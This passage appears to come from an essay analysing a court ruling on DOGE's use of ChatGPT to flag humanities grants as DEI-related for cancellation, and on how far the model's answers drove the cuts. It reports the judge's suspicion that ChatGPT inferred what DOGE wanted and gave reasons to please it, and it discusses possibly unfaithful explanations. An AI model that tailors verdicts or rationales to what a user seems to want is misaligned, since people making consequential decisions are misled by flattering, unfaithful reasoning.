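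The ruling does not forbid officials to use reasons from a language model. McMahon mocked the worst rationales at length, but she also wrote that their coherence was irrelevant, because the government had set out to eliminate grants for the ideas it thought the grants expressed. More coherent rationales from ChatGPT therefore would not have saved the cancellations. A case would be much harder to decide if an agency applied a lawful standard and adopted a model's sound but possibly unfaithful reasons.

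Even with all these documents, we can't be sure how much ChatGPT's answers affected any one grant. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so a "yes" was enough to end one. Grants that got a "no" could still be cancelled. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists, about 420 more than the 1,057 that McMahon counts as cancelled because of DEI, and it spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years. A grant that got a "yes" might therefore have been cancelled even without that answer.

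It is also unclear what produced each "yes". Fox's question required the verdict before the explanation, as in the label-swap studies, so the explanation may have come too late to influence the verdict. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted and supplied reasons to please it. That is possible, but she cited no test of it. If Fox asked about each project in a separate session, the model could not have detected a pattern in his requests. The court record preserves the question and more than a thousand project descriptions, so someone could still delete the word "inclusive" from the whaling museum's description and ask again to see whether the answer changes, although OpenAI may since have changed or retired the model that Fox used.
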